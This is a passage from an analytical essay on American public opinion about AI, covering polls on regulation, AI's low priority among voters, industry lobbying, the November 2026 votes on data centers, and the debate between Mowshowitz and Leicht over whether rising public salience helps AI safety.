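People still lean toward caution when the question is worded more neutrally. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral version of YouGov's question about pausing some AI development, and found 51% in favor and 25% against. Support was lower than the 58% to 61% YouGov had found with its own versions, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

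More recent evidence covers attitudes to AI as a whole. Our World in Data, a research publication, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and all five had the result given in the title. The Chamber's poll had the opposite result, with 33% of likely California voters positive about AI and 26% negative. But that was two years earlier, in the state with the most to gain from the industry, and 37% were neutral, so the five surveys are better evidence of what Americans think now. They support Mowshowitz's view that AIPI did not create the public's suspicion of AI, although people can be negative about AI without supporting a particular law.

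On particular policies, a small change in the question can still change which answer wins. The Chamber's respondents preferred to have AI policy set at the federal level, by 51% to 25%. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead "if Congress remains inactive", 47% said it should, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. AIPI and Ball told respondents to assume that Congress would do nothing, while the Chamber didn't specify. Neither wording is deceptive, but the assumption can reasonably change the answer. In *AI #72*, Mowshowitz thought the best argument against a California law was that a national one would be better, and that the strength of this argument depended on whether Washington could pass one.

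The local data center ban in AIPI's June 2026 survey is an even clearer case. Support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the institute changed only the alternative offered. Respondents leaned toward restricting AI both times, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of the public. But a legislator who saw only the 57% would think most voters wanted the ban, although many of them preferred other rules when AIPI offered that choice.

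## If so many people worry about AI, why do so few vote on it?

Most people who worry about AI worry more about other things. In 2023, AI was the most important political issue for fewer than 1% of Americans, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys. When pollsters asked about AI alongside other threats, people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Most still agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with that doesn't require people to rank AI above every other issue, but naming it as their top issue does.

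AI was still a low priority for voters in 2026. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, which Jain reported for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI highly, or roughly a third of the 6%. Most people who prioritize AI therefore seem to be concerned about something other than extinction, probably jobs in many cases.

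The rise from under 1% to 6% looks larger than it was, because The Argument let people pick two issues, while the 2023 figure is for a single issue. In May, Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) cited a survey by David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, in which AI ranked 29th. A month earlier, the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue, according to a summary of *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). Both can be right, since an issue that starts near zero can climb quickly and still rank low.

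The most recent evidence comes from the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that voters in exit polls were fed up with high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption in the Trump administration. He also saw anger at AI and large technology companies throughout the results, but does not list it among the complaints in the exit polls.

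### Why politicians can ignore a large majority

A voter may want universal healthcare and also oppose abortion, but no major candidate offers both. From the New World's *Salience and Political Evolution* uses this example to explain that such a person's vote depends largely on which issue feels more urgent. Similarly, voters who want safety tests for AI may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, so candidates gain little by promising the tests.

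Many voters also see no party to reward for its position on AI. A reader commenting on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) cited a poll in which 51% either did not care about AI or saw no difference between the parties on it. The equivalent share was around 20% for immigration, crime, the environment and abortion.

AI companies and their trade groups, by contrast, follow bills closely. In October 2025, in *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz covered the defeat of AB 1064, a California bill on chatbots and child safety. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, had each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the state on this and other bills in the first half of the year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, echoing the opponents' argument that it might keep minors from using AI tools at all, and signed a weaker bill. Mowshowitz was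 struck by how small the sums were compared with what was at stake. After reading the bill, he also thought the lobbyists had a point, because companies might have found its standard impossible to meet. Even if the lobbyists were right, the case shows how little an organized group has to spend to be heard.

The sums have since grown. By July 2026 technology leaders were putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). One early target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who wanted independent safety testing of the most advanced AI. In *AI #161 Part 2* (March 2026), Mowshowitz thought the attacks were "absolutely" backfiring in Bores's race, but that their main purpose was to scare other politicians. That could work even if Bores won, because a legislator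 who supports AI rules can expect expensive attack ads, while the voters who agree with him may never hear about his support.

### What Mowshowitz expects

Mowshowitz grants that salience is low, as his donor guides show, but his weekly posts focus more on what will happen when people start to act on their dislike of AI. In the October 2025 post, he discussed polling, published by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that found large majorities of every group wanted to hold AI companies liable for a wide range of harms. He called this "the setting for future fights" and told the companies to notice that people who had not voted supported liability least, which meant the electorate was less friendly to the companies than the population as a whole.

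He had reservations about some of what voters might demand. He thought chatbots probably could not survive, even in a weakened form, if companies were liable whenever a chatbot's advice led to harm. He wanted people to be able to sue when a company had failed to take reasonable care, especially if the harm was catastrophic or fell on third parties.

In *AI #156 Part 2* (February 2026), Mowshowitz wrote that people hate AI "mostly for the wrong reasons". He was responding to Sun's account of a week among AI's critics in Washington, and he observed that none of the concerns she listed was catastrophic and that many were "phantoms". Sun's friends at AI companies had told her they had no time to deal with such worries. Mowshowitz replied that they should make time and could afford to, with hundreds of billions of dollars coming in, and he thought it would be good for business.

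Neither post predicts when AI will become a voting issue. Mowshowitz seems to think that events and prominent people are most likely to change minds. In October 2025 he wrote that if a long pause in AI development proves necessary, it will take "much, much stronger evidence" to win support for one in time. In *AI #183* (August 2026), he hoped that Bill Gates's public warnings about AI would lead "the Very Serious People", not voters, into a "preference cascade", in which people who privately share a view begin to say so once others have. He also noted that Gates had not connected AI's progress with the danger of cyberattacks until real incidents occurred.

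The Argument's staff also think events will matter most. In their discussion of the poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers will stay theoretical to voters who don't see them in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs feared it would take a crisis to change that. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it.

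The fights Mowshowitz expected came within a year, though his forecast was too general to be a demanding one. By August 2026 candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes how two governors retreated. Greg Abbott of Texas endorsed an "audit" of data center development, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania issued an executive order restricting it. However, the public was fighting over data centers rather than liability for what chatbots say.

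Mowshowitz came closer to a specific warning in *AI #161 Part 2*. He agreed with Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, that Bores was exactly the opponent AI companies should want, because he understood the technology and looked for rules that achieved a lot at low cost. Mowshowitz expected their other opponents to look for rules that achieved little at high cost. That autumn, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). These advertisements fit the warning, although the attacks on Bores may have had nothing to do with them.

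### What the data center votes show

On November 3, 2026, residents voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The measures varied. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies that want tax breaks.

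The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Before the vote, *Washington Post* reporter Clara Ence Morse put environmental concerns first, followed by energy prices, in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

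Some of the anger was directed at government rather than AI. Sun visited Wisconsin and Michigan expecting people to be angry about jobs or suspicious of the AI companies. She told Silver, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, that many more than she expected were furious at their local governments. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion. An organizer there told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that rural voters saw the same officials closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

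These results are better evidence than a survey, because the votes had consequences. They show that people will act against part of the AI industry when it causes problems near their homes. They are weaker evidence about salience, since a ballot measure puts the question directly to everyone who turns out. A person who ranks data centers 29th among the country's problems can still vote to keep one out of town. Opponents had also probably already organized in the places that held votes.

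Races between candidates are a better test of salience, but they are harder to interpret. Newton reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and that in Ohio Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom Brown called "the face of data centers". But both winners are Democrats, and their party did well across the country in an election dominated by prices, Iran and corruption, so nobody can tell from the results alone how many votes data centers moved.

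The measures provide almost no evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk. A voter who thinks AI is harmless might still vote against a data center to protect his electricity bill, and blocking it does little for someone who fears extinction if the company builds in the next county instead. None of the reported reasons concerned an AI system escaping human control.

Mowshowitz would probably have disagreed with many of these voters. He has long considered the water used by data centers too small to worry about, and in *AI #161 Part 2* he opposed halting or banning their construction in America because he thought the alternatives were worse. He was discussing a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction until Congress passed safeguards. He objected that a legislator who wants safeguards should write a bill containing them. A town's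 refusal of one project is a much smaller step than a national halt. Mowshowitz (2026) opens *AI #193*, published two days after the vote, by mentioning the election only as a possible reason for a quiet week in AI.

### Would these opinions survive a political fight?

People usually answer questions even about things they have barely considered. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter argued that such answers are easily swayed and do not affect how people vote or which leaders they trust. There is good evidence that some answers about AI are fragile. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, and referred to the public's true attitudes "insofar as they exist".

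Another commenter largely agreed but replied that most people lack settled beliefs on most topics, so AI is not unusual. On this view, the polls at least indicate that people would be very concerned about AI's risks if they started paying attention. A third said that Rethink Priorities had studied polling on low-salience issues at length, and that answers to such polls are not always so unreliable.

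Much depends on whether the parties take opposite sides. Voters often follow their own party's leaders on unfamiliar questions, and if half of them see no difference between the parties on AI, they have not yet had much guidance. Support for SB 1047 was weaker when the question named prominent opponents. The data center votes are somewhat reassuring because opposition held up in real elections. But those voters could see how a data center might harm them, and the effects of safety tests for an AI model are harder to see.

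Mowshowitz accepts that the public's views are weakly held, and he has not fully answered this objection. His belief that people want more regulation than is wise suggests an answer. If he is right, support could fall a long way in a partisan fight and still leave a majority for a moderate bill. This answer would fail if one party turned against regulation altogether.

### Should safety advocates want voters to care more?

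Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks advocates of AI safety should be wary of the issue becoming more important to voters. In *Seductive Salience*, he expects that once voters care about AI, the politics will follow the national mood more than the facts about the technology. If people fear losing their jobs to AI, they will blame it for unemployment whatever the cause. Politicians will then attach AI to causes they already champion. He thinks this is how Sanders, a longtime critic of corporate power, came to support a pause.

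According to Leicht, this kind of anger is good at stopping legislation. A loose coalition that included Nashville artists and people who fear extinction defeated attempts in Congress to pass a moratorium, though its members agreed on little else. Rules for the most advanced AI need more precision, and he fears crude ones would do harm, for example by leading companies to use their best systems only internally. He would rather have experts and industry negotiate such rules quietly, and have good proposals ready for issues like jobs that will reach voters anyway.

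The obvious objection is that this keeps the public out of the decision. Leicht says this concern keeps him up at night, but he argues that elected officials are entitled to try a solution and let voters judge the result. A more practical objection is that companies have little reason to negotiate while the public isn't paying attention. He replies that companies that refuse will face angrier opponents and worse laws later. That may be true, but it relies on companies giving up an advantage now to avoid a backlash that might never come.

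Others see more to gain from public attention. Herd argues that opinion can change suddenly, as it did before the COVID lockdowns, and that advocates should use the 2028 primaries to find a president who takes the danger seriously. He expects most candidates to sound cautious about AI by then, so advocates would have to pick one who means it. Leicht concedes that people who think catastrophe very likely will accept whatever progress they can get.

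Mowshowitz only partly fits that description, because although he fears extinction, he had rejected an alliance with AI's other opponents before Leicht's essay appeared. In October 2025 he wrote that empowering people with bad arguments and then stepping back "would not go well". By February 2026 the industry's attacks on moderate safety advocates had made the idea more tempting, though he was still "very much not there". Part of Leicht's warning therefore doesn't apply to him, since both men expect that relying on other groups' anger at AI would produce bad policy.

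Leicht wants to keep the most delicate questions away from voters for as long as possible, while Mowshowitz wants to persuade people of true things with true arguments. Mowshowitz's approach is more open, but it takes time, and by November 2026 more voters had turned out against the industry over electricity bills than over the risk of extinction.
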